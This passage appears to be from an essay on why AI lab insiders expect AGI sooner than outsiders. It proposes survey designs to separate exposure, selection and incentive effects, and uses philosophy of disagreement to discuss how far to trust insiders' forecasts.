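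It would also help to ask recruits, before they start, what probability of AGI within five years they expect to give in two years' time. A recruit who now says 20% but expects to say 40% can't be anticipating evidence alone, because if she expected the evidence to raise her estimate, she should have raised it already. She may expect her colleagues or her shares to influence her.

### Access without shares, and shares without access

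The two years that arose after joining could come from access or from shares. Government evaluators help to separate them because they test unreleased models, but labs don't pay them in shares. Sales staff at a lab own shares but usually see much less of its unreleased research. If all four groups answered the same questions twice, the average changes might look like this:

| | No lab shares | Lab shares |
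|---|---|---|
| Little access | Academics: 4 years earlier | Sales staff: 4.5 years earlier |
| Access | Government evaluators: 5.5 years earlier | Lab researchers: 6 years earlier |

Access adds 1.5 years in both columns, and shares add 0.5 years in both rows. Five years of the seven-year gap would then predate the job, 1.5 would come from access and 0.5 from shares.

The two effects might not simply add together. If owning shares makes hopeful results more convincing, the dates given by people with both shares and access could move by more than the sum of the two separate effects. If the lab researchers' dates had moved by eight years instead of six, the extra two years would come from the combination, and a study couldn't assign them to either cause alone.

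Evaluators also don't see everything that lab researchers see. An evaluator may spend a few weeks testing a finished model for dangerous abilities, without having watched a year of training runs. The comparison could then understate how much access shortens timelines and overstate how much it raises risk estimates. Evaluators have incentives of their own, because a government is more likely to fund an institute if the danger seems serious.

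Sales staff are an imperfect comparison for a different reason. They hear about the company's ambitions every day and have to persuade customers that its products will keep improving, so their extra half-year might come from colleagues or from repeating the sales pitch, not from shares. A lab's contractors and visiting researchers, if they get no shares, could help separate the influence of colleagues from that of shares.

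An informal poll at METR hints at what AI evaluators believe. The person who reported it guessed that about 80% of the staff gave a median date before 2030 for AI able to automate 95% of fully remote jobs, but warned that the method wasn't robust. Pay in lab shares can't easily explain these early dates, since METR's staff don't work for a lab. But people who join METR already tend to take advanced AI seriously, and nobody published what these staff expected before they joined.

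### What each explanation predicts

Asking researchers for risk estimates as well as timelines makes the explanations easier to distinguish, because owning shares in a lab should affect the two answers differently than worry about AI would.

| Explanation | Timelines | Risk estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | Change after people gain access, and stay changed after they sell their shares. Outsiders follow when the evidence becomes public. | Can rise or fall, depending on the evidence. Change most among people who see evidence of danger. |
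| Selection | Already short among applicants. After joining, change no more than those of similar people elsewhere. | Already high among applicants for safety jobs. Group averages change when people join or leave. |
| Incentives acting on belief | Shorten as a person's stake grows, even without access. The same in anonymous and named answers. | Fall as a stake in a lab grows. Rise among people whose grants or standing depend on the danger. |
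| Incentives acting on speech | Shorter in named answers than in anonymous ones. Lengthen soon after people leave. | Lower in named answers than in anonymous ones, except where alarm is rewarded. |

Suppose a recruit's timeline shortens in her first year and her risk estimate doubles. Her shares might explain the shorter timeline, but they are a poor explanation for the higher risk estimate. If her risk estimate halves instead, exposure and incentives both remain plausible, and a study would need one of the designs below to choose between them.

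### Following everyone who applies

An independent team could survey all of a lab's applicants, then survey them again a year or two later, whether or not they got the job. Rejected applicants are in some ways a better comparison group than professors, because they wanted the same work as the people the lab hired.

This design would also show how much selection happens at application and how much at hiring. Suppose all applicants give an average date of 2041, the people the lab hires give 2040, and academics who never applied give 2045. Four of the five years in the initial gap would then come from who applies, and one from whom the lab chooses.

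Applicants might write what they think the lab wants to read, so the team would have to convince them that the lab would never see their answers. Many rejected applicants would join a rival lab and gain access there. Others might decide that AGI was hype because that makes the rejection easier to bear. Still, this is probably the most informative design that a lab could realistically support, since it would only have to send every applicant a link.

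Researchers could survey PhD students without a lab's help and wait to see who joins a lab, but they would need a very large sample. In *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers*, Miserocchi, Noray and Wu (2026) followed about 150,000 computer science researchers and found that the share of new PhDs who joined one of six large technology companies doubled to 11% between 2005 and 2020. At that rate, about 110 of 1,000 students would join those companies, and only some of them would work on frontier models.

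The same study compared researchers who had papers accepted at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, with similar researchers whose papers were rejected. Acceptance raised the chance of moving to one of the six companies by two to six percentage points over the next one to three years. Reviewers often disagree about borderline papers, so acceptance depends partly on luck, which makes it close to a random push into industry.

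The push from acceptance is far too weak for a survey of the same authors to show whether it also changed their timelines. If acceptance leads an extra 5% of authors to move, and moving shortens their timelines by two years, the average timeline among accepted authors shortens by only 0.1 years. If individual changes have a standard deviation of eight years, a study would need about 100,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that. Miserocchi and colleagues studied about 18,000 authors in total. The six companies also don't include OpenAI or Anthropic, and acceptance itself might make someone more optimistic about the field.

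### Selling shares

When staff leave a lab, they lose access to its models but often keep its shares. If they sell the shares later, their stake changes while their access stays the same. A study could survey former staff monthly and check whether their timelines lengthen, or their risk estimates rise, after a sale.

People choose when to sell, so a change of mind could cause the sale rather than result from it. Asking them every month would help to show which came first. A belief that began as wishful thinking might also survive the sale, so finding no change wouldn't prove that money had never mattered.

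Lock-ups, the periods after a stock market listing when insiders can't sell, avoid part of this problem because the company sets the dates. According to MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026), after the first sales on the opening day, Anthropic releases more shares on December 15, January 5, January 19 and February 2, and a further 1.7 billion just after it reports its annual results. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Outlines Early Resale Dates as Selby Warns on AI Market* (2026) reports that those four dates apply to other restricted shares, so the next important date for most staff is probably the results announcement.

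Researchers could question the same employees a week before and a week after that date. Few people's access to models would change in those two weeks, so a shift in their answers would suggest that money influenced them. But the largest release comes on the second full trading day after the results, so staff will also have just learned how fast the business is growing. Employees have known the schedule for weeks and may already have adjusted their thinking. And because the date is the same for everyone at Anthropic, the comparison group would have to come from another company.

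The end of a lock-up also isn't always the first chance to sell. Some Anthropic employees had already sold part of their holdings privately to investors before the listing, according to *Anthropic Confidentially Files for What Could Be the Largest IPO Ever*. The questionnaire would need to ask how much money people have at stake, not just whether they own shares. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a class of employee stock with limited votes and no economic rights, so an employee could truthfully report owning Anthropic stock that will never earn her anything.

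A lock-up study is cheap and lock-up dates are public, but the study is unlikely to settle much. Most people won't sell all their shares at once, and even a real effect could be too small to detect.

### Giving some staff a new model first

If a lab gave a new model to a randomly chosen half of its teams in March and to the rest in April, researchers could measure the effect of access. They would survey everyone before March, just before April, and in May. If access matters, the first half's answers should change by the second survey, and the other half's should catch up by the third. Both halves work for the same company and own shares in it, so neither selection nor equity could easily explain that pattern.

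In METR's November 2026 pilot, experimenters randomly gave people one of two models for the same research task, which shows that randomizing access to models is practical. Asking participants two questions about timelines and risk before and after the task would have taken only a few more minutes. But both models were already in use, so the answers would have been weak evidence about the effect of seeing an unreleased one.

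The main obstacle inside a lab is that staff talk to each other. If the first teams quickly share impressive results with everyone else, both halves see much of the evidence at about the same time and the study finds little difference. Labs would also be reluctant to delay a useful model for a survey, although they may already introduce some models in stages for security reasons.

Unequal access to AI systems may cause more disagreement in the future. In 2025, Field and colleagues found that 17 of their 25 interviewees expected companies or governments to increasingly keep the AI systems best at coding and research to themselves. If they are right, the evidence that staff and outsiders see will differ even more, and this design will become more useful.

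### Anonymous answers and paid forecasts

A survey could test whether staff say what they believe by randomly assigning half of them to answer under their own names and the other half to answer anonymously. A difference between the two groups' answers would show that incentives affect what staff say. The survey wouldn't detect wishful thinking, which affects both named and anonymous answers.

Open letters are a poor substitute. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic called for more freedom to criticise their companies. Six of them, nearly half, withheld their names, according to The Hill, compared with about a quarter of the early signers of the July 2026 statement on pacing AI development. The difference may mean that staff have become less afraid to speak, or it may arise because several employers supported the 2026 statement, whereas the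 earlier letter criticised them. Neither figure covers people who didn't sign.

Staff who don't trust a promise of anonymity could answer through a list experiment. Half of them see three harmless statements, and the other half see the same three plus "AI has at least a 10% chance of killing everyone". Each person reports only how many statements they agree with. If the averages are 1.4 and 1.7, about 30% agree with the extra statement, but nobody can tell which people they are. The estimate is less precise than one from a direct question. With 500 people in each half, it could easily be wrong by 11 percentage points in either direction.

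If people are paid for accurate forecasts, they lose money by exaggerating. Suppose a $1,000 prize shrinks in proportion to the squared difference between a forecast and the outcome. Someone who believes an event has a 40% chance loses $240 on average if she forecasts 40%, and $330 if she forecasts 70%. A study could offer this prize to a random half of lab staff and a flat fee to the rest. If the staff offered the prize predicted slower progress than those paid the flat fee, the latter were probably exaggerating.

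Murphy and colleagues already pay LEAP's panelists partly for accuracy, but all the panelists can win the prizes, so there is no flat-fee group for comparison. The method also works only for questions that someone can settle soon, such as next year's benchmark scores, so it can't reward correct predictions of human extinction.

### Getting lab staff to answer

Labs have reasons to discourage all of this. The 2024 letter, quoted by Computer Weekly, said that AI companies hold "substantial non-public information" about their systems and that confidentiality agreements stopped staff from raising concerns. If the average date that a lab's researchers gave for AGI suddenly became three years earlier, rivals could guess that a training run had gone well, even though the date itself isn't a trade secret. Investors could too, now that Anthropic is a public company. Publishing the answers after a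 year's delay would reduce this problem without spoiling the research.

Anonymity is harder to protect in a panel than in a single survey, because researchers have to connect each person's answers over time. Field and colleagues used pseudonyms, made employers' names less specific and let interviewees check their quotes, but most of the people they invited didn't take part. In a panel, respondents could each invent a code and use it in every round. But someone's role, employer, starting month and share value may together identify her, so the researchers could publish results only for fairly large groups.

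Large groups will be hard to assemble. Of the 1,640 people LEAP invited from industry, only 57 (3.5%) completed at least one of its first surveys, compared with 11% of invited policy researchers. The number of experts who completed a survey fell by 23% between the first and second rounds, but by only 4% after that.

Assuming the same eight-year standard deviation, detecting the two-year effect of a lab job would take about 250 people in each group. At LEAP's rates, finding 250 recruits who answer twice would mean inviting about 9,300, far more than Anthropic employs. Detecting the half-year effect of shares would take about 4,000 people in each group, probably far more evaluators than governments employ. A study of realistic size could therefore detect a large effect of the job, but it probably couldn't determine how much of a small effect came from access and how much from money.

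People who answer a survey may also differ in their beliefs from people who don't. Murphy and colleagues found that 28% of LEAP's respondents had ties to effective altruism, compared with 14% of those they invited. Tracking how each person's beliefs change accounts for differences in their initial beliefs, but the results can still be biased if people stop answering because they have changed their minds.

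Finding people again after they change jobs is also difficult. Akcigit and colleagues found that researchers who moved permanently from universities to industry published 65% fewer papers a year, so a study that contacts people through their publications will lose many of the people most important to include. The government earnings records that the team used avoid this problem. With respondents' permission, survey researchers could use these records to learn when each person changed jobs and what they earned, but they would still have to ask about shares.

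### Panels that could add the questions

LEAP is the best place to start because its organisers plan monthly surveys for at least three years and record where participants work when they enrol. By spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute had matched the answers of 264 experts and superforecasters across two rounds. Researchers can use changes in the answers of people who stayed in the same job to estimate the effect of shared events in the model.

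LEAP would need to ask four more things:

- whether the person has changed jobs since the last round, and when
- whether they used an unreleased frontier model in the past month
- what share of their wealth depends on AI companies
- whether their work is mainly on safety, capabilities or something else.

The survey would also need many more people from frontier labs, and ideally some who are about to join one. The main questions would have to keep the same wording in every round, because a change in the definition of AGI could make it look as if respondents had changed their minds.

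The survey that compared economists with AI company staff used a method that would also be useful for studying views of risk. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) asked people how likely slow, moderate and rapid AI progress were, and then what each would do to the economy. Experts disagreed about the long-run economy mainly because they had different views of what very capable AI would do, rather than of how soon it would arrive. LEAP already asks about catastrophe under slow and rapid progress separately. Repeating those questions after respondents join labs would show whether the job changes how fast they expect AI to improve or how dangerous they think it is.

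Members of a newer panel have no financial stake in the frontier labs, but they also lack lab staff's access. In 2026, Q16 PBC began recruiting volunteers for a free quarterly assessment of AI capabilities, arguing that the heads of frontier labs have a conflict of interest. The panelists could serve as a comparison group for lab staff, but people who volunteer because they care about AI safety are not a neutral group.

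The quickest study would recontact the 2,778 AI authors who gave forecasts in October 2023. Some have probably joined frontier labs since, so their earlier answers could serve as a baseline. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) describes how a team recontacted 352 people from a 2016 survey about three years later. Only 84 responded, and the team could match 49 of them to their earlier answers. People with undergraduate degrees from Asia, who had expected human-level AI much sooner than others in the 2016 survey, made up 14% of respondents and 29% of nonrespondents, although the difference wasn't significant once the team accounted for other characteristics.

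At the same rate, recontacting the 2023 authors would produce about 390 matched respondents, if the organisers can still link answers to names. If 5% of them (about 19 people) had joined a frontier lab, the estimated effect of the job could be wrong by nearly four years in either direction. That is too imprecise to detect a two-year effect but precise enough to rule out a ten-year one.

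## Whether the origin of insiders' views should change how far to trust them

Nobody has yet measured how much exposure, selection and incentives each contribute to what frontier lab staff believe. Outsiders still have to decide how seriously to take these insiders when they say that AGI is close or that it could kill everyone. A common argument for distrusting them goes like this:

1. Insiders' views have causes unrelated to the truth, such as an optimistic temperament or a large holding of shares.
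2. A view with a cause like that is weak evidence.
3. So outsiders should discount insiders' views.

Insiders' views probably do owe something to exposure, selection or incentives, but that alone doesn't make the views weak evidence. Even where it does, it is a reason to discount insiders' opinions, not their arguments.

### Causes unrelated to the truth

Vavova (2016), in *Irrelevant Influences*, calls an influence irrelevant if it affected a belief but has no bearing on whether the belief is true. The shares owned by Mara, the lab researcher in the earlier examples, fit this definition. They may have led her to expect AGI sooner, but her owning them has no effect on when AGI arrives. An internal test result is relevant because it depends on what the model can do.

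Selection can involve either kind of influence, since recruits may have come to expect AGI through optimism or through evidence before they applied.

The phrase "you just believe that because" hides this difference. In *You just believe that because*, White (2010) gives the example of believing that a friend's baby is a boy because he remembers its name is Owen. The memory helps cause the belief and also justifies it. "You only think AGI is close because you work at a lab" could therefore be a criticism or a compliment, depending on whether working there exposed Mara to social pressure or good evidence.

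### The genetic fallacy and when origins matter

The genetic fallacy is the mistake of judging a claim true or false only by where it came from. Suppose an engineer dreams that a bridge has a cracked beam. The dream is not evidence of a crack, but if she then inspects the bridge and finds one, the fact that a dream led her to look doesn't weaken the finding. Similarly, a researcher can start to expect AGI soon for a bad reason and later find a good one.

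A belief's origin is sometimes a reason to doubt it. Vavova points out that if a woman learns a hypnotist made her believe that Portland is the capital of Maine, she should doubt that belief, even though the hypnosis has nothing to do with Maine. Philosophers call an argument that uses a belief's origin to undermine it a debunking argument. It can show that someone lacks a good reason for a belief, but not that the belief is false.

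Vavova's rule is that people should revise a belief to the extent that they have good independent reason to think they are mistaken. A reason is independent if it doesn't rely on the disputed belief or the arguments for it. She imagines an experiment in which people watch a video and then read data on whether pet therapy helps chronically ill elderly patients. Afterwards, the experimenters reveal that half the videos contained subliminal messages and everyone who saw those messages interpreted the data as the messages suggested.

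A participant who found the data convincing can't argue that because pet therapy works, she must have been in the half that didn't see the messages. She has a 50% chance of having seen them and should become less confident. The experimenter could in theory have seen such messages too, but has no evidence of it and needn't worry.

The same distinction applies to lab staff. Mara's shares could have biased her, but to justify discounting her view heavily, a critic needs evidence that shares usually bias people in her position, and by how much. Research on drug companies makes it plausible that money causes some bias, but nobody has measured this bias in AI forecasts.

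Vavova's main example comes from the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who chose Oxford over Harvard for graduate school in 1961. He later noticed that philosophers of his generation who had studied at Oxford tended to accept a sharp distinction between statements that are true by meaning and those that are true because of how the world is. Those from Harvard tended to reject it, although they knew the same arguments. Cohen thought the two universities were equally good, so he had no independent reason to think he had picked the one that got this right. Vavova concludes that he should have become less confident. He could have kept his confidence if, for example, he had known that Harvard's students were more likely to be swayed by a charismatic teacher.

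A lab and a university aren't equal in this way, at least on how fast AI is improving. METR's investigation of Anthropic gives an independent reason to think lab staff see relevant evidence that professors don't. So Mara needn't worry much that she would have had a longer timeline as a professor.

Anthropic's staff signed the July 2026 statement on pacing AI at about three times the rate of OpenAI's staff. If that reflects a real difference in how dangerous they think AI is, and neither lab has better evidence of the danger, people at both labs should be less sure of their risk estimates.

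According to Vavova, White thinks irrelevant influences on belief are worrying only because they draw attention to disagreement. She objects that people brainwashed by a dictator would have reason to doubt their beliefs even if nobody disagreed. If she is right, complete agreement within a lab would not remove the reason to doubt a view that hiring or pay had produced.

White also warns against demanding that people independently prove their reliability, since that would lead to doubt about nearly everything. Vavova's rule avoids this problem because it requires a reason to think someone is mistaken before doubting them. An outsider who refuses to listen to lab staff until they prove they are unbiased is applying the standard White warns against, which no professor could meet either.

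### Opinions and arguments

If Mara says only that she expects AGI in three years, the value of her testimony depends on how reliable she is. But if she publishes a graph and explains why the trend should continue, she is giving an argument that Daniel, the professor from the earlier examples, can check himself. Her shares don't affect whether that argument is sound.

Most claims combine reasoning that anyone can check with evidence that readers have to take on trust. Anyone can check the algebra in Kwa's estimate of how much AI helps Anthropic's researchers, but the estimate starts from the company's own figure for the increase in code. Readers who suspect Anthropic's motives have reason to question that figure, but not the algebra. Readers have only METR's testimony about the evidence that Anthropic redacted from METR's report.

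In *Reflection and Disagreement*, Elga (2006) separates trust in an adviser's information from trust in her judgement. A drunk weather forecaster may interpret excellent data badly, while a sober one may reason well but not know that her listener has been secretly seeding the clouds. If the sober forecaster puts the chance of rain at 5%, the listener should consider what chance she would give if she knew about the seeding, rather than adopt her figure or ignore it.

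Lab staff have unusually good information about their models, while selection and incentives are mainly reasons to doubt their judgement. Daniel may also know things they don't, such as how slowly hospitals adopt new software. He can ask when Mara would expect AI to do most hospital work if she knew that too.

Elga proposes that when people disagree with an adviser, they should defer to her in proportion to how likely they would have thought her to be right before they worked through the disputed question. He imagines two friends who think they are equally good at judging horse races. They disagree about the winners of many races and never learn the results. If one friend is 70% confident in his own pick each time, he will end up almost certain that he is the better judge, although he has learned nothing about who is more accurate.

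It is a mistake for a sceptic to count every short timeline from a lab as further proof that lab staff exaggerate, or for a lab employee to count every professor's doubts as further proof that academics are out of touch. Both claims need evidence other than the disagreement itself, such as a record of past forecasts.

That evidence is much harder to find for catastrophic risk. Elga describes two friends, Ann and Beth, who disagree about abortion and about most questions connected with it, including souls and rights. Once Ann sets those questions aside, she has no neutral basis for deciding how far to trust Beth. Similarly, people who disagree about the probability of an AI catastrophe often also disagree about whether AI will have goals of its own and whether humans could turn it off.

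Some philosophers think Elga gives other people's opinions too much weight. Kelly (2010), in *Peer disagreement and higher-order evidence*, argues that the original evidence still counts alongside the spread of opinion. If Daniel has found a real error in an argument for short timelines, he shouldn't disregard it because many lab employees accept the conclusion. But he should check his reasoning, since they may know something that answers his objection.

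### What exposure justifies

If experience at a lab explains insiders' views, outsiders should defer to insiders more on some subjects than on others. The ratings in the table are rough judgements.

| Subject | What lab staff have that outsiders lack | Extra trust it justifies |
|---|---|---|
| What an unreleased model can do | Direct tests of the model | A lot |
| How good next year's models will be | Early results and knowledge of the lab's plans | Some |
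| When AI will do most jobs | Little, because the answer also depends on other industries | A little |
| Whether AI will cause a catastrophe | Early sight of how new models misbehave | A little, and only for some steps of the argument |

Feedback is one reason for the differences. An engineer who predicts that a model will pass a test may find out within weeks whether she was right and learn from her mistakes, but she can't check a prediction about a catastrophe in 2040 this year.

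Exposure can still provide evidence about danger. If a new model deceives its testers, the staff who see it learn something important before anyone else. But to infer a risk of human extinction from that deception, they also need assumptions about how much more capable future models will be and whether safety methods will improve. Seeing the deception first doesn't make them better at judging those assumptions.

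Even on current models, measurements deserve more trust than impressions. The developers in METR's 2025 trial believed AI had made them faster when it had slowed them down. Once a lab publishes its evidence, outsiders no longer need to rely on staff to know what it contains.

### Many voices that count as few

Suppose 1,000 lab employees give an average date of 2031 for AGI. If their errors were independent, most of the errors would cancel out and the average would be very precise. But if labs attract people who are unusually optimistic about AI, many of the errors will be in the same direction, and asking more employees won't make the average much more accurate.

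The number of independent opinions that *n* people are worth is:

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)r)

Here *r* is the correlation between any two people's errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. If each person's error has variance *v*, the average of *n* correlated errors has variance v(1 + (n − 1)r) ÷ n, and the average of *m* independent errors has variance v ÷ m. Setting these two variances equal and solving for *m* gives the formula.

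With 1,000 people and a correlation of 0.2, the result is 1,000 ÷ 200.8, or about five.

| Correlation between errors | 10 people count as | 100 people count as | 1,000 people count as |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 0.05 | 6.9 | 16.8 | 19.6 |
| 0.2 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5.0 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

However many people answer, their answers can never count as more than 1 ÷ r independent ones. Suppose each person's error combines a part shared by everyone at the lab, typically about four years, with a personal part, typically about eight. Variances use the squares of these numbers, so the correlation r is 16 ÷ (16 + 64), or 0.2. Averaging 1,000 answers almost eliminates the personal part but leaves the four-year shared error unchanged.

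Clemen and Winkler (1985) showed more generally in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* that dependent sources are worth as much as a smaller number of independent ones, and that the value of each additional source can fall very quickly.

Nobody has measured the correlation among lab staff, so the figure of five is only an illustration. Exposure could also cause correlation, for instance if the same misleading test result led 1,000 employees to make the same error. Outsiders could correct for a shared error if they knew its size. For example, if they knew that selection made insiders' dates five years too early, they could add five years and trust the result.

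Copied opinions are an extreme case. If Mara's colleague Ben repeats whatever she says about AGI, true or not, his agreement seems to add nothing. But Coady, in *When experts disagree*, rejects the general principle that opinions which aren't independent carry no extra weight. If Ben chose to follow Mara because he checked her past forecasts, his agreement is some evidence that she is reliable.

Outsiders should give more weight to agreement between people with different backgrounds than to the number of people who agree. If METR's staff, whom a lab neither hired nor pays in shares, examine the lab's data and reach the same conclusion as its employees, that should count for more than another 100 employees agreeing.

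### Would they have said it anyway?

Incentives affect how much an outsider can learn from a statement. Suppose an executive says his company's next model will be a major advance. He would say this 90% of the time if it were true and 80% of the time if it were false, because it pleases investors either way. A listener should multiply her odds that the claim is true by 90 ÷ 80, or 1.125. If she first thought it 20% likely, she should now think it only about 22% likely.

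Another executive admits that her company's safety tests would miss a serious fault. Because the admission will worry investors, she would make it only 50% of the time if it were true, and 10% of the time if it were false. Her admission therefore multiplies the odds that the claim is true by five, which raises a listener's estimate of its probability from 20% to about 56%. She is less likely than the first executive to speak up when her claim is true, but her statement is much better evidence.

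Silence can also be informative. The first executive has a 10% chance of not promising a major advance if the advance is real, and a 20% chance if it isn't. If he makes no promise, the listener's odds should halve, lowering her probability that the advance is real from 20% to 11%.

These figures have to count honest mistakes as well as lies. If executives often misunderstand their own safety tests, the second executive might make her admission 40% of the time when it is false, and the admission would then multiply the odds by only 1.25. This is why a costly act like Daniel Kokotajlo's refusal to sign OpenAI's exit agreement is strong evidence that he was sincere but weaker evidence that he was right.

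It can also be hard to tell which statements serve the speaker. People disagree, for example, about whether talk of extinction is marketing. An outsider who isn't sure whether a warning helps or harms the person giving it should use a factor closer to one.

Testimony from someone with an interest in the outcome can still be informative. A shareholder who has tested a model might call it dangerous 60% of the time if it is and 20% of the time if it isn't, so their warning would triple the odds that the model is dangerous. The same warning from a bystander with no shares and no knowledge of the model would leave the odds unchanged if they were likely to call it dangerous half the time in either case.

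### The same tests for academics and critics

Outsiders who apply these discounts only to lab staff will trust academics and critics too much. Selection also partly explains professors' views, since doubters had less reason to join labs. A professor can't answer this by saying he was lucky to escape the hype, just as Cohen couldn't answer by saying he was lucky to choose Oxford.

Academics' errors are probably correlated too, since they read the same papers and learn from each other. If the correlation were 0.2, the 2,778 AI authors who answered the 2023 survey would count as about five independent people, as would 1,000 lab employees with the same correlation. If it were 0.1, the survey respondents would count as about ten. Their errors may well be less correlated than those within a single lab, because they have many different employers, but the survey's larger size adds almost no further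 advantage.

Interests can also make academics' statements less informative. A professor who works on alternatives to language models might have an 80% chance of predicting that scaling will soon stall if it will, and a 70% chance if it won't, so his prediction would be only weak evidence. He would deserve much closer attention if he said that scaling was likely to succeed and that his own research might not matter. Similarly, a critic who makes a living exposing AI hype has a reason to call each new model overhyped, and a campaigner against AI risk has a reason to call it alarming.

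Academics and critics may still know more than lab staff about some subjects. A labour economist who has never seen an unreleased model is probably a better guide to how quickly companies will replace workers, because she studies labour markets and not because she is outside the industry.

### Insiders or a broad sample?

The case for trusting insiders is that they see more, which can outweigh their biases. 80,000 Hours acknowledges that AI company leaders have a motive to hype their work, but argues that outsiders shouldn't ignore them, because they know the technology best and have the best view of the next generation of models. It expects progress to be slower than the leaders predict, though perhaps by only a few years, given their fairly good record on recent progress.

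This case is strongest for people who have seen the relevant results. A recruiter at Anthropic may know less about its unreleased models than an outside evaluator does. The case is also stronger for timelines than for risk estimates.

Others would give more weight to broad samples of experts, which include people with different employers, interests and theories of AI. A survey of thousands of researchers is much less likely to leave out sceptics than a discussion among one lab's staff. But 80,000 Hours points out that research and forecasting require different skills. A specialist in one type of algorithm may be poor at judging trends across the whole field. Researchers also gave very different dates for automating all tasks and for automating all occupations, which suggests that many hadn't thought the questions through.

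A broad sample can still show that a danger is worth taking seriously. 80,000 Hours compares the situation to 30% of experts saying that a plane will explode and 70% saying that it won't. Most passengers would refuse to board, despite the lack of consensus. The comparison is persuasive partly because missing a flight does little harm. Delaying a technology that might cure diseases could do much more harm, so the same split among experts wouldn't be enough to decide what to do about AI.

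80,000 Hours gives some weight to every group's forecasts. That is sensible when nobody knows which group is more biased, but it doesn't guarantee a more accurate forecast. If insiders' predicted dates were three years too early and academics' were 15 years too late, the midpoint would be six years too late, a larger error than the insiders' own.

A better approach is to vary the weight given to each group by subject. Insiders' views deserve the most weight on what models can do now and will do soon. Access helps less in judging catastrophic risk, so a broad sample of researchers deserves more weight there than on benchmarks, and the arguments matter more than either group's average view.

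### Judging without knowing the mix of causes

Parliament of Australia's *Expertise and public policy* suggests that policy makers faced with rival experts ask whether they can follow the arguments, who seems more credible, who has more experts on their side, who has an interest and who has a good track record. A person can answer most of these questions without knowing why insiders believe what they do. For AI, a count of the experts on each side should count only independent opinions. An expert's interest matters to the extent that they would have made the same statement if it were false.

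The calculation can also include uncertainty about what caused someone's view. Daniel thinks there is a 20% chance of AGI within five years, and then hears Mara say that it will arrive by then. If she is following the evidence, she would say this 75% of the time if it were true and 25% of the time if it were false. If her temperament or her shares determined her view, she would say it whether or not it were true. Daniel doesn't know which explanation is right.

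| Chance that Mara would have said it whatever the evidence | Factor by which Daniel multiplies his odds | His new probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3 | 43% |
| 20% | 2 | 33% |
| 50% | 1.4 | 26% |
| 80% | 1.12 | 22% |
| 100% | 1 | 20% |

In the middle row, Mara has an 87.5% chance of making the statement if it is true (the average of 75% and 100%) and a 62.5% chance if it is false (the average of 25% and 100%). Dividing the first by the second gives 1.4.

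However little Daniel trusts Mara, his estimate never falls below the 20% he started with, because even complete distrust gives him no reason to think that AGI is further away. A sceptic who believes the labs are hyping AGI needs a separate argument to conclude that it won't happen soon.

The exact discount won't always matter. Daniel might make the same choice about learning to use AI tools at 22% as at 43%, but a different choice about giving up a long research project. In *On the Practical Significance of Irrelevant Factors*, Yarandi argues that in "gray cases", learning about an irrelevant influence can be a reason to investigate further even when it isn't a reason to abandon the belief. Daniel could ask Mara what she expected before she joined the lab and which results changed her mind, then check whether anyone outside the lab has reproduced those results.
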